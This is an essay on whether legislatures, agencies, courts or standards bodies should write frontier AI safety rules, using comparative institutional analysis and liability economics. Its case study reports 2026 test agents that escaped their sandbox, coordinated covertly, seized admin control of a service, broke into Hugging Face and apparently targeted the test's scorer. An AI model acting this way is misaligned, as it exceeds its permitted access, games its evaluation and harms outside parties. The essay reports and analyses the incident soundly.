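# Who should make the safety rules for frontier AI: legislatures, agencies, courts or standards bodies

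## The four institutions and the interests at stake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. A general-purpose model learns from very large and varied data and can then write, program, answer questions or operate software, whereas a narrower system, such as one that recommends videos, does a single job. The companies that train frontier models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislatures, agencies, courts and standards bodies can each set, in some way, what developers must do to keep their models safe. People who agree that there should be rules often disagree about which of these institutions should write them.

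In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI more pointedly, as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. They deliberately wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, and a definition limited to proven danger would come too late. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and judged that the models available in 2023 did not yet appear to pose risks of that severity.

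Few companies make these models because few can pay for them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms produce them. Venture capital is even more concentrated. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a finding that California had drawn $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

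A developer's customers pay for its model, accept its terms and can leave. Some of the harm from a frontier model falls on people who have no such agreement with the developer. Economists call such harm a negative externality. It can come from misuse, as when a customer uses a model to harm a stranger, or from accident, when the model does damage that nobody asked for. A person who falls ill from a pathogen that someone else designed with a model's help bought nothing from the developer and had no say in how it tested the model.

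### The break-in at Hugging Face

A small but well-documented accident of this kind happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning that software let them take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its commercial models have, to measure the models' full ability.

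According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents got around their isolation starting on 8 July and reached the public internet, where they found login credentials that users of other services had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

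OpenAI let investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, and METR's reading is that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

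The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A school or a clinic would probably have had fewer resources for this.

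On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research environment. Staff traced it to a run of the same cybersecurity test, saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. Still, this episode bears most directly on who should make the rules, because everyone who weighed the risk of carrying on worked for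 OpenAI, and Hugging Face did not know about the risk.

### Who decides, who takes part, when, and with what force

Suppose someone other than OpenAI decided how a developer may run such a test. The four institutions that could do so differ in who decides, who may take part, whether the decision comes before or after harm, and what makes it binding.

| Institution | Who decides | Who may take part | When | What makes it binding |
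|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members, often subject to an executive's veto | In principle anyone: voters, lobbyists, witnesses at hearings | Mostly before harm | The statute, backed by penalties or lawsuits |
| Agency | Appointed officials, using powers that a statute gives them | Anyone who answers a consultation, and the firms that officials deal with regularly | Mostly before harm, with later revisions | Regulations with the force of law, backed by fines, orders or licences |
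| Court | A judge, sometimes with a jury | The parties: someone with a legal claim, and whoever they sue | Mostly after harm | The judgment, which binds the parties and can guide later cases |
| Standards body | Members of a technical committee, by consensus | Members, which in practice means those who can send experts | Before harm | Nothing at first; a law, a regulator or a contract can later require compliance |

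The institutions' roles overlap more than a table shows. An agency can punish after the fact, and a judge can forbid conduct that has not yet hurt anyone.

A lawsuit that followed the break-in illustrates the court's row. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. As Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the attorney general sought an order against the practices he complained of, the return of money that people and organisations had lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He relied on state unfair competition and public nuisance law, which applies to businesses of every kind. No court had ruled on the allegations when he filed. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

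Who may take part matters just as much in court, because a judge can rule only on a case that somebody with a recognised claim decides to bring. Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but its chief executive chose not to sue. TechSpot reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) that he wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead, along with full records of what the models had done. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, did sue. It had not suffered the break-in, so it pleaded a different harm. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it told the court that it had had to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

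### One goal, several rules

Choosing a safety goal is separate from choosing who decides what it requires. Almost nobody objects to the goal that developers should take reasonable care, but that goal does not specify whether a developer may test an agent's hacking skills with the safeguards off. The answer depends a good deal on who decides what counts as reasonable care.

California legislators tried to set such rules with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. On the published facts, the Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that threshold, so this duty would probably not have applied to it. Legislators also had to define in advance which models the bill covered.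 They chose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

An agency with the same three words in its founding statute might write something closer to a manual. Its officials could specify which networks a test may access, how quickly staff must report an alert like the one of 27 June, and who may halt a run. After July, they could have rewritten it without going back to the legislature.

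A judge would write none of this in advance. The question at trial would be whether a careful developer, knowing what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, would have stopped the run. If not, OpenAI would be cleared and other developers would know that they may do the same. If so, other developers would become more cautious, although they might still have to guess how serious an alert must be before they should stop.

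In a standards body, engineers would draft the rules, and many of them would probably work for the developers. They would likely define things an engineer can check, such as how many independent barriers must stand between an agent and the internet. A developer could ignore the standard until a law or contract required compliance. Apart from the California bill, these are guesses about what each institution would do, but they show that people who agree on the goal can still disagree about the rule.

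### Concentrated and diffuse interests

An interest is concentrated when a few people or firms each have a lot at stake, and diffuse when many people each have a little at stake. Either kind can have the larger total at stake.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million and spare each of 100 million people an expected loss of $20. The public would gain $2 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion, so on these figures the rule is worth having. But each developer has $200 million at stake, while each member of the public has only $20. The cost of following the decision and being heard in it therefore does much to determine who takes part.

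The concentrated side may still be right. If the rule spared each person only 50 cents, the public would gain $50 million at a cost of $1 billion, and the developers would be right to fight it, even though far more people stood to gain than to lose. The public also has interests on both sides. Anderljung and colleagues expected AI's benefits to include better medicine and cheaper education, and the people who would enjoy them are as scattered as the people at risk. Governments have mixed stakes too. The Los Angeles Times article that described California's suit against OpenAI also reported budget projections in which AI investment helped to move the state from deficit to surplus.

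Harm can turn a diffuse interest into a concentrated one. Before July, Hugging Face was one of a great many organisations that an escaped agent might have entered, so it had little reason to spend money influencing how OpenAI ran its tests. After 13 July it had a great deal at stake and the evidence to press a claim. Institutions that act before harm occurs therefore deal mostly with potential victims who do not know whether they will be harmed, while a court can deal with a victim who knows it has been.

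The public's interest stays diffuse even after an incident, so someone has to represent it. State attorneys general have claimed that role. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* warned of consequences far beyond the companies that develop AI systems. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reported that a nonprofit's complaint similarly accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

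### When no institution acts

Someone has to decide whether a test goes ahead, which alerts matter and when to stop. If no legislature, agency, court or standards body has decided, the developer does, and its own safety policy (its statement of the tests and safeguards it will apply to its models) becomes the default rule. Inaction by these institutions therefore gives rule-making power to the developer. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the power to make these decisions.

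There is a case for leaving the rules to developers. They know their systems best, have reputations to protect, and can act within hours. OpenAI blocked the test from running on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible on 25 July, faster than any legislature could have acted. But a developer that writes its own rule can generally rewrite it, and it does not bear the losses of a company like Hugging Face unless somebody makes it pay. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

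Outsiders also take part only as far as the developer allows. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR said that, apart from removals noted in its text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting choices. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give the details. OpenAI says that its effort to understand such incidents has been "extensive and transparent".

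General law still applies, which is how California could sue without any statute on frontier AI. Schneier on Security asked in August why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. When a legislature passes no bill, developers in effect decide beforehand what is safe enough, and judges may review that decision afterwards if a victim, a nonprofit or a public prosecutor brings a case.

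## Participation costs and the two kinds of bias

Neil Komesar, an economist and law professor at the University of Wisconsin, developed comparative institutional analysis, a method for comparing institutions that centers on the imbalance between concentrated and diffuse interests. In his view, an institution's decisions depend largely on who finds it worthwhile to take part. He counts any process by which a society reaches decisions as an institution, and he usually compares the political process, the courts and the market. For frontier AI, the market means that developers set their own safety rules and customers who dislike them go elsewhere.

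*In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis* (Komesar 1981) developed the idea in a dispute with the legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner had claimed that judge-made law tends to promote economic efficiency while much legislation does not, and he relied on studies of how special interests distort statutes. Komesar largely accepted that special interests distort statutes, but he pointed out that concentrated groups also have an advantage in litigation, and that markets leave out people whose stake is too small to justify the trouble of a transaction. Since every institution is imperfect, he called one "inefficient" only if it works less well than an available alternative. Proof that a legislature fails therefore can't establish who should make a rule without an equally close look at the court or agency that would take over.

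Arguments about AI often skip the step of comparing institutions. One person says that Congress is too slow for a technology that changes every few months, so an agency should write the rules. Another says that companies capture agencies, so lawsuits would work better. Both may be right about the institution they reject, but they haven't compared it with the one they prefer. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, Komesar (1996, first published in 1994) made this comparison for problems ranging from the reform of accident law to the writing of constitutions.

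One of Komesar's examples in 1981 was *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), in which landowners near a New York cement plant sued over its pollution and won. The court awarded them damages instead of ordering the pollution to stop, because it thought such an order would close the plant at a cost far above the landowners' losses. A dissenting judge would have issued the order. He worried that many other people in the Hudson Valley suffered from cement dust but would never sue, so damages would understate the cost of the pollution. Komesar thought that either judge could have been seeking the efficient result. They disagreed about how well a court accounts for small losses to many people.

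### When taking part pays

Komesar says he derived his analysis from the work of two economists, Ronald Coase and Mancur Olson. Coase showed the importance of transaction costs, the costs of finding, making and enforcing a bargain. If these were zero, a factory and its neighbours could bargain to an efficient outcome. Harm to outsiders persists partly because real bargaining has high transaction costs.

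Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on an interest all their members share because each member benefits from success whether or not they helped. Each is therefore tempted to let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to act alone, and the others notice who is not contributing. A large group usually has neither advantage. It may still organise if it can compel people to contribute, as a union with compulsory dues does, or offer contributors something that nobody else gets.

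The reasoning fits in one line, although the notation is a formalisation and not Komesar's own. A person or firm takes part in a decision when

p × s > c

Here p is how much taking part changes the probability of the outcome they want, s is their stake in that outcome, and c is the cost of taking part. That cost includes finding out that a decision is coming, working out which outcome would be better, organising, and making a case.

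Komesar gives most weight to the cost of information. His example in *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Poiares Maduro and colleagues, 2014) is product safety. A large manufacturer knows what a safer product would cost, whether regulation is likely and how to weaken it. It also knows whether its next dollar would be better spent in a courtroom, a legislature or an election campaign. The average buyer knows little of this and has little reason to learn it. Komesar does not think such buyers are foolish, since the same person may be very well informed about something in which she has a large stake.

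The condition leaves out duty, anger and the enjoyment of a fight. People vote and write letters even when they have almost no chance of changing anything, so the condition probably predicts who will keep up an effort for years better than it predicts who will sign a petition.

### Five developers and 100 million households

Suppose a rule would cost each of five developers $400 million and be worth $50 to each of 100 million households. The households would gain $5 billion in total and the developers would lose $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. A developer that spends $10 million on lobbying can cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Taking part at all would cost a household $100, mostly in the value of its time.

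For a developer, p × s is 10% of $400 million, or $40 million, which is four times the cost of lobbying. A household would gain only $50 even if it were certain to decide the outcome alone, and taking part would cost it $100. So all five developers lobby and no household does, even without bribery or deception. Each developer's lobbying reduces the households' expected gain by $500 million and saves the developers a combined $200 million.

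Developers can free ride too, since each would prefer the other four to pay for lobbying. But lobbying is still worthwhile for a developer if its own effort moves the outcome by more than 2.5 points, and five companies can fairly easily agree to split the cost.

The households could outspend a developer if they acted together. At 20 cents each, they would raise $20 million. If that money raised the rule's chances by 10 percentage points, every household would get an expected $5 for its 20 cents. Yet each household is better off keeping its 20 cents, because doing so would lower the chance of success by only about one in a billion, an expected loss to that household of five millionths of a cent.

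Now suppose the $50 is an expected loss. Each household has a 1 in 40,000 chance of losing $2 million, and the rule would remove that risk. Without the rule, about 2,500 households will suffer the loss, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A household that has been harmed can sue for $2 million. Litigation costs much more than $100, so say it costs $200,000. The household should sue if its chance of winning is better than 10%, and a lawyer may agree to cover the cost for a share of the award. Someone who would never have appeared before a legislature therefore has good reason to go to court after being harmed.

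The threat of a single suit would not lead a developer to adopt the safeguard, because losing the suit would cost $2 million and the safeguard would cost $400 million. The threat of many suits might be enough. If 1,000 of the 2,500 households were going to sue and win, the five developers would owe $2 billion, as much as the rule would have cost them. If more than 1,000 were going to win, adopting the safeguard voluntarily would be cheaper. This assumes that victims can trace the harm to a developer and that developers can pay. The economist Steven Shavell based his comparison of liability with regulation partly on doubts about these two assumptions.

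The result also depends on how the harm is distributed. If the same $5 billion were spread as a $50 loss to every household, perhaps through slightly more fraud, nobody would sue, just as nobody lobbied. A class action, which combines many people's claims in one suit, can help. Komesar thought in 1981 that class actions were potentially valuable but left serious gaps, and he saw no reason to expect more from them than from comparable reforms of legislatures, such as controls on lobbying.

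### Bias toward the few and bias toward the many

When the five developers take part and the households do not, the result is what Komesar calls minoritarian bias. In the encyclopedia entry *Politics*, Komesar explains that a minority with large gains per head can prevail over a majority whose total loss is far greater, because each member of the majority loses too little to organise or even to notice.

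Majoritarian bias can arise from the same distribution of stakes. Suppose that everyone understands the proposal and votes on it, and that each vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to gain or lose. A rule worth only $5 to each household would bring the public $500 million at a cost of $2 billion, but it would still pass by 100 million votes to five. Which bias to expect depends on whether the many take part. Komesar traces concern about both biases to the framing of the American constitution, when James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay recognised both dangers in *The Federalist* but seem to have feared majorities more.

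Having honest officials does not remove minoritarian bias. Komesar and colleagues consider an official who wants to serve the public but does not know everything. The official has to rely on information from others, and groups with high stakes per head supply more of it and present it better. Selection can have the same effect, because among candidates with sincere but different views of the public interest, those whose views suit the well-represented group are more likely to be elected or appointed. For frontier AI, the reliance on information from others is probably the more serious problem, since developers hold much of what an official would need to know about their models.

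More openness may not help either. Komesar and colleagues warn that extra procedures can make decisions more expensive and so favour those who can afford them. In the household example, nobody would take part even if a reform halved the cost to $50, while another round of hearings would give the developers another chance to press their case.

A passive majority sometimes becomes active, and the participation condition suggests how. Some members may have far more at stake than the rest, such as a victim's relatives or nonprofit staff whose careers and convictions are tied to the issue. They have reason to learn what the legislature is doing, and once they know, they can easily tell everyone else. Taking part may then require only the minute it takes to send a prepared message, instead of costing $100. Strictly, even that minute does not meet the condition when the sender's chance of changing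 the outcome is one in many millions. But irritation or a sense of duty can outweigh so little effort, and a legislator who fears for her seat does not need to hear from all 100 million households before she responds.

A shocking event has a similar effect, but faster. News coverage informs people who never looked for the information and raises their estimate of what they could lose. The Hugging Face break-in did modest damage, and the response came mainly from attorneys general and a nonprofit, whose job is to act for other people. An accident that killed people would probably prompt a much wider range of people to get involved.

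Rousing the majority can also replace one bias with the other. Gregory Shaffer, a law professor who applies Komesar's method to international trade, gives an example in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he writes, American majorities were justifiably concerned about their security, but minorities felt the resulting policies most severely. After a deadly AI accident, voters might well support the rule that costs $2 billion and brings $500 million in benefits. The losers could be small firms or university researchers who build on freely available models and cannot afford to comply, rather than five rich companies. The people who rouse a majority are a concentrated interest too, and they may overstate the danger or promote the remedy that suits them.

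### People who cannot take part

For some people p is zero, so no stake is large enough to make them participate. An American developer's model might harm someone in Kenya or Bangladesh, but she cannot vote in an American election, and an American legislator loses nothing by ignoring her. Komesar and colleagues include people outside the state among those a majority may be willing to harm disproportionately.

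Shaffer studied a case of this in Thailand. The United States had banned shrimp from several Asian countries because they did not require large trawlers to use devices that let endangered sea turtles escape. Many people share the goal of the American law, but those who bore its costs had no voice in how it worked. The ban gave producers almost no time to adjust and no money to help them comply, and Shaffer reports that shrimp farmers killed themselves after it wiped out their investments. The affected countries were able to turn to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal body interpreted trade law in a way that pressed the United States to correct how it had applied its rules to foreigners.

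That route would probably be of little use to people abroad who fear an unsafe AI model, because trade law mainly addresses barriers to trade, and a lax safety rule is not a barrier. They may be able to sue in an American court after being harmed, if they can afford it, or persuade their own government to regulate the models a developer sells in their country. Moving the decision to a global body would formally include more of them, but Komesar and colleagues point out that as a political community grows, each member's stake may shrink while the cost of effective participation rises. A household that does not find it worthwhile to lobby its own legislature is unlikely to lobby a global body.

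### Objections to the method

Critics complain that comparative institutional analysis involves so many variables that it can support almost any conclusion. Komesar's own analysis of *Boomer* gives them some support, since it shows how a judge could reasonably reach either result. Shaffer adds an example from trade. Economists usually treat a tariff as minoritarian bias, because it protects a few producers at the expense of many consumers. But free trade can impose severe losses on a few workers for a small benefit to everyone else, which looks like majoritarian bias. Shaffer also notes that participation and institutions shape each other. He concludes that Komesar offers an analytic framework for deciding what to look for, not a testable model.

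The household example has the same weakness. The developers' victory counts as minoritarian bias only because the rule was worth $50 to each household. If it were worth less than $20, the public's total gain would be smaller than the developers' loss, and the lobbying would have stopped a bad rule. People who disagree about AI safety disagree about that number. Komesar's method can be used to predict that households won't participate whether the rule is worth $50 or $15 to them, but not to determine which figure is right.

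Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar, agrees that institutions need to be compared but doubts that anyone can collect the evidence in time for it to be useful. According to Shaffer, Vermeule thinks judges should keep to the text of a statute and, where it is ambiguous, leave its meaning to agencies or legislatures. Shaffer objects that this makes the same institutional choice whatever the circumstances. Still, Vermeule's worry is fair for AI, because if judges or legislators wait for a proper study of the alternatives, it may describe models no longer in use.

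Shaffer calls comparative institutional analysis "empty" without evidence of how institutions work in practice, and his research at the World Trade Organization is a good argument for that. He arrived in Geneva with the view, common among American academics, that the organisation favoured trade over the environment. Representatives of developing countries told him that his questions were already based on a rich country's view of what "environment" meant. He then tabulated from the minutes of meetings who had spoken on which issues. The main division was between richer and poorer countries, and advocacy groups mostly took the same side as their own governments. The equivalent for AI would be to count who testifies, who answers an agency's consultation and whose wording ends up in the final rule.

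Scholars also disagree about what the comparison should measure. The legal scholars Daniel Cole and Joel Trachtman, who also compare institutions, use efficiency, so the best institution is the one that produces the most welfare after costs. Komesar studies participation and leaves the choice of goal open. Shaffer, who sides with Komesar, thinks it presumptuous to prescribe a single goal for every policy, though he has written with Trachtman and regards the two approaches as compatible. Komesar himself describes inefficiency as a failure of participation. In his account, for example, a factory pollutes too much because the people downwind take no part in the bargaining.

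Cole and Trachtman have a point, because participation alone cannot show that a decision went wrong. The judgment that something had gone wrong in the household example came from comparing $5 billion with $2 billion, which is a test of efficiency. An empty hearing room would not have been enough evidence, since people also stay away from decisions that do not matter to them. But dollar totals favor the rich because, as Komesar noted in 1981, what people are willing to pay depends on what they can afford. If a rich household would pay $90 to avoid a risk and a poor one could spare only $10, an average of $50 gives the rich household's safety nine times the weight. Developers are also likely to supply many of the cost figures used in an efficiency test, and nobody may have been in the room to question them.

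Other critics think the method leaves out too much, because it explains outcomes by incentives and omits institutions' habits and professional cultures. Two agencies that hear from the same people might write different rules if one employs mostly engineers and the other mostly economists. Brescia (2018), in *Understanding Institutions*, objects that Komesar recognises only three kinds of institution and treats each as a single block. This matters for frontier AI because two of the four candidates, agencies and standards bodies, have no separate place in Komesar's categories. The participation condition still applies to them, though. In a standards body, for instance, the main cost of taking part may be the salary of an expert who can attend meetings for several years.

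Komesar's most useful warning may be that institutions tend to get worse under the same conditions. He made the point in 1981 against Posner's account of property disputes. Posner argued that if a man keeps using his neighbour's garage, a court should forbid it, because the two can easily agree on a rent. If a factory pollutes a town, bargaining is too hard and the court should set a price by awarding damages. Komesar replied that litigation is hard in the town for the same reasons as bargaining. There are many victims, each has lost only a little, and the losses are difficult to prove. Komesar and colleagues extend this to institutions in general. As the number of people affected and the complexity of the issue grow, markets, legislatures and courts all get worse, but not necessarily at the same rate, and the difference in rates gives one of them an advantage.

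Frontier AI affects many people and is technically complex. If that complexity doubled the price of lobbying to $20 million, the developers would still lobby, since doing so is worth $40 million to each of them. But if expert witnesses raised the cost of the injured household's lawsuit from $200,000 to $1 million, the household would need a better than even chance of winning to justify suing, and many households with good claims would give up. On these figures, complexity hurts the court more than it hurts the developers' position in the legislature, although a lawyer who could reuse the same experts in hundreds of cases would reduce the cost of each one.

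Complexity also affects what a court can decide. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm, and their owner argued that the tugs towing them should have carried radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled for the barge owner, since an ordinary person can judge whether a ship should be able to receive storm warnings. In medical cases, courts usually defer to what doctors customarily do, and Komesar attributes the difference to how hard it is for a jury to assess medicine for itself. The question of whether a developer isolated its agents properly looks closer to the medical question than to the one about radios. If a court deferred to custom there, a handful of developers would set the standard by which they were judged.

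## Information costs and the timing of rules

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand could decide what the tug owners should have done because he could learn enough about tugs. Storms were a familiar danger, a radio would have picked up the weather reports, and radios were cheap. Any institution that makes a safety rule needs similar information: how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, how much a precaution would reduce it, and what the precaution would cost. A precaution is worth requiring when

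(p₀ − p₁) × h > c

Here p₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, h is the size of the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. An institution's information costs are what it must spend to estimate these numbers well enough.

All of these quantities are hard to estimate for frontier AI. The worst accidents have never happened, so nobody can find p₀ by counting past cases. When *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examined how to regulate these models, tests for dangerous capabilities still lacked established best practices, so p₁ is uncertain too. The cost c includes delayed releases and useful features that a developer has to switch off, and outsiders can see little of either.

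### Why developers know more, and sooner

Developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers can also pay far more than other research institutions and give their staff unrestricted access to the models. Developers invented many of the methods that a regulator might want to require. OpenAI, for instance, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training.

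Developers also learn things earlier. They can watch a model during training, months before a customer or an official sees it, and they know about near misses that never become public. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company knew about the alert, so no legislator or judge could have responded to it.

But the developer may still know too little. The staff who looked into that alert advised that the run could continue. Developers may also know less than others about parts of the risk outside the model. An intelligence agency probably knows better which groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and a hospital knows better how long it could treat patients with its computers down.

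Government testing lets officials find out for themselves what a model can do. A public testing body, such as the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mainly improves the estimate of how likely harm is and learns much less about what a precaution would cost the developer. Disclosure duties can cover more, because they can require a developer to hand over its test results, safety plans and incident records. But a developer that never runs a test has no bad result to report, so a disclosure duty can discourage testing unless the law also requires the test.

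Schuett and colleagues therefore want regulators to have investigative powers as well as a right to information, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They also suggest requiring a safety case before each new frontier system goes into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so missing evidence counts against the developer.

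One sketch of a safety case limits the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. The developer argues that its model is too weak to cause such an event, and supports this with tests whose thresholds outside experts helped to choose. The thresholds include a margin for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model. Once the model's capabilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

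No test could measure a probability that small directly, so much depends on whether the experts chose the right limits. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient. They report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. They also report that critics think safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. A safety case makes it easier for a regulator to obtain information, but the regulator still needs staff who can recognise a bad argument.

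### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents. Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful. Under regulation, a public authority requires precautions in advance. He identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

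Liability has an advantage over regulation when developers know more than the agency. Suppose a precaution would spare society $100 million a year in expected harm, but an agency cannot tell whether it would cost the developer $50 million or $150 million. Society loses $50 million if the agency requires the precaution and it costs $150 million, or if the agency does nothing and it would have cost $50 million. A developer that knew the cost and expected to pay for all the harm it caused would choose correctly without having to convince anyone. This works best if the developer must pay whether or not it was careless, because a court that has to decide what a careful developer would have done needs much of the same information as the agency.

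On this factor alone, frontier AI looks like a case for liability. The next factor points strongly the other way.

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the precaution's benefit to society is twice its cost. But the developer is worth only $20 billion and cannot lose more than that, however large the judgment, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. A developer that cares only about money will not spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, even if it knows every number exactly and is certain that a court would find it liable.

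In general, such a developer buys a precaution that removes the risk only if

p × min(h, y) > c

where p is the yearly chance of harm and y is what the developer is worth. With these figures, y would have to exceed $50 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI, given how much venture capital they have drawn, are very probably worth more than that. This weakens the example for them, but perhaps by less than it seems. A company's market value is mostly a forecast of its profits, and an accident that killed thousands of people would lower the forecast just as the claims arrived. The harm could also be larger. Buhl and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as one form of catastrophe. At the same odds, a developer worth $200 billion that might cause $500 billion in harm would refuse any precaution costing more than $200 million, although society would gain from one costing up to $500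 million.

Insurance could close the gap, but the developer worth $20 billion would not choose to buy it, because full cover would cost at least $100 million a year and most of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the law required full cover, and the insurer charged $100 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, the developer would spend the $50 million on the precaution. The insurer would need to be able to check that the precaution was in place, and to pay $100 billion if the accident happened. A tax of $100 million a year on running the model without the precaution would have the same effect, and the developer could afford it, but the government would need to know that the yearly risk was 0.1%. An agency that ordered the precaution would only need to know that the expected harm was more than $50 million.

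The chance of escaping a judgment also weakens liability. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of enabling $2 billion of fraud, an expected harm of $20 million a year. If victims trace the fraud to its model and win only one time in four, the developer expects to pay $5 million a year, so it will refuse to spend $10 million a year on a precaution that would prevent the fraud. A court could correct this by awarding four times the damages, or $8 billion, which a developer worth $20 billion can pay. Multiplying damages would not help with the $100 billion accident, because the developer could not pay even the original amount.

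Frontier developers could escape lawsuits for several reasons. A criminal may hide which model they used, or may have used several. The harm may fall on many people who each lose too little to sue, or on people abroad. Even when Hugging Face, a technically skilled victim, quickly noticed the intrusion, OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its own agents with it. A victim who had to establish that connection without the developer's records would often fail.

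Administrative cost is the hardest factor to judge. Shavell (2000) estimates in *Economic Analysis of Law* that litigation costs more than a dollar for each dollar a victim receives. If that ratio held for the $100 billion accident, victims would receive less than $10 billion of the developer's $20 billion. But most legal costs arise only if there is an accident, and a $10 billion legal bill with a 0.1% yearly chance averages $10 million a year. An agency has to pay its staff every year, and if it spent $50 million a year supervising five developers, that would also be $10 million for each. The ratio may not hold for a disaster of this size, and one team of inspectors can watch for many risks at once, so these figures show only that neither system is obviously cheaper.

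The factors favor different approaches for different harms. Liability suits an accident like the one at Hugging Face fairly well, because the damage was modest, the victim knew about it and the developer could pay. Regulation suits a catastrophe, because a developer may be unable to pay and a judgment would come too late to help those killed. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constraining activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. Knowledge is the factor that complicates the argument for regulating catastrophic AI risk, because an agency that knows too little may require the wrong precaution, imposing a cost without removing the danger.

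Courts make mistakes too, and fear of those mistakes can discourage useful work. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) modelled firms whose activity is worth more to society than to the firms, before counting any harm to outsiders. Such a firm may do too little if it fears a mistaken judgment, and they found that adding regulation to litigation can sometimes improve the result. A developer whose model helps medical researchers may be in this position, because the developer collects only part of the benefit. A clear rule in advance could make the developer more willing to proceed, if courts gave some weight to compliance.

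### Precise rules and open standards

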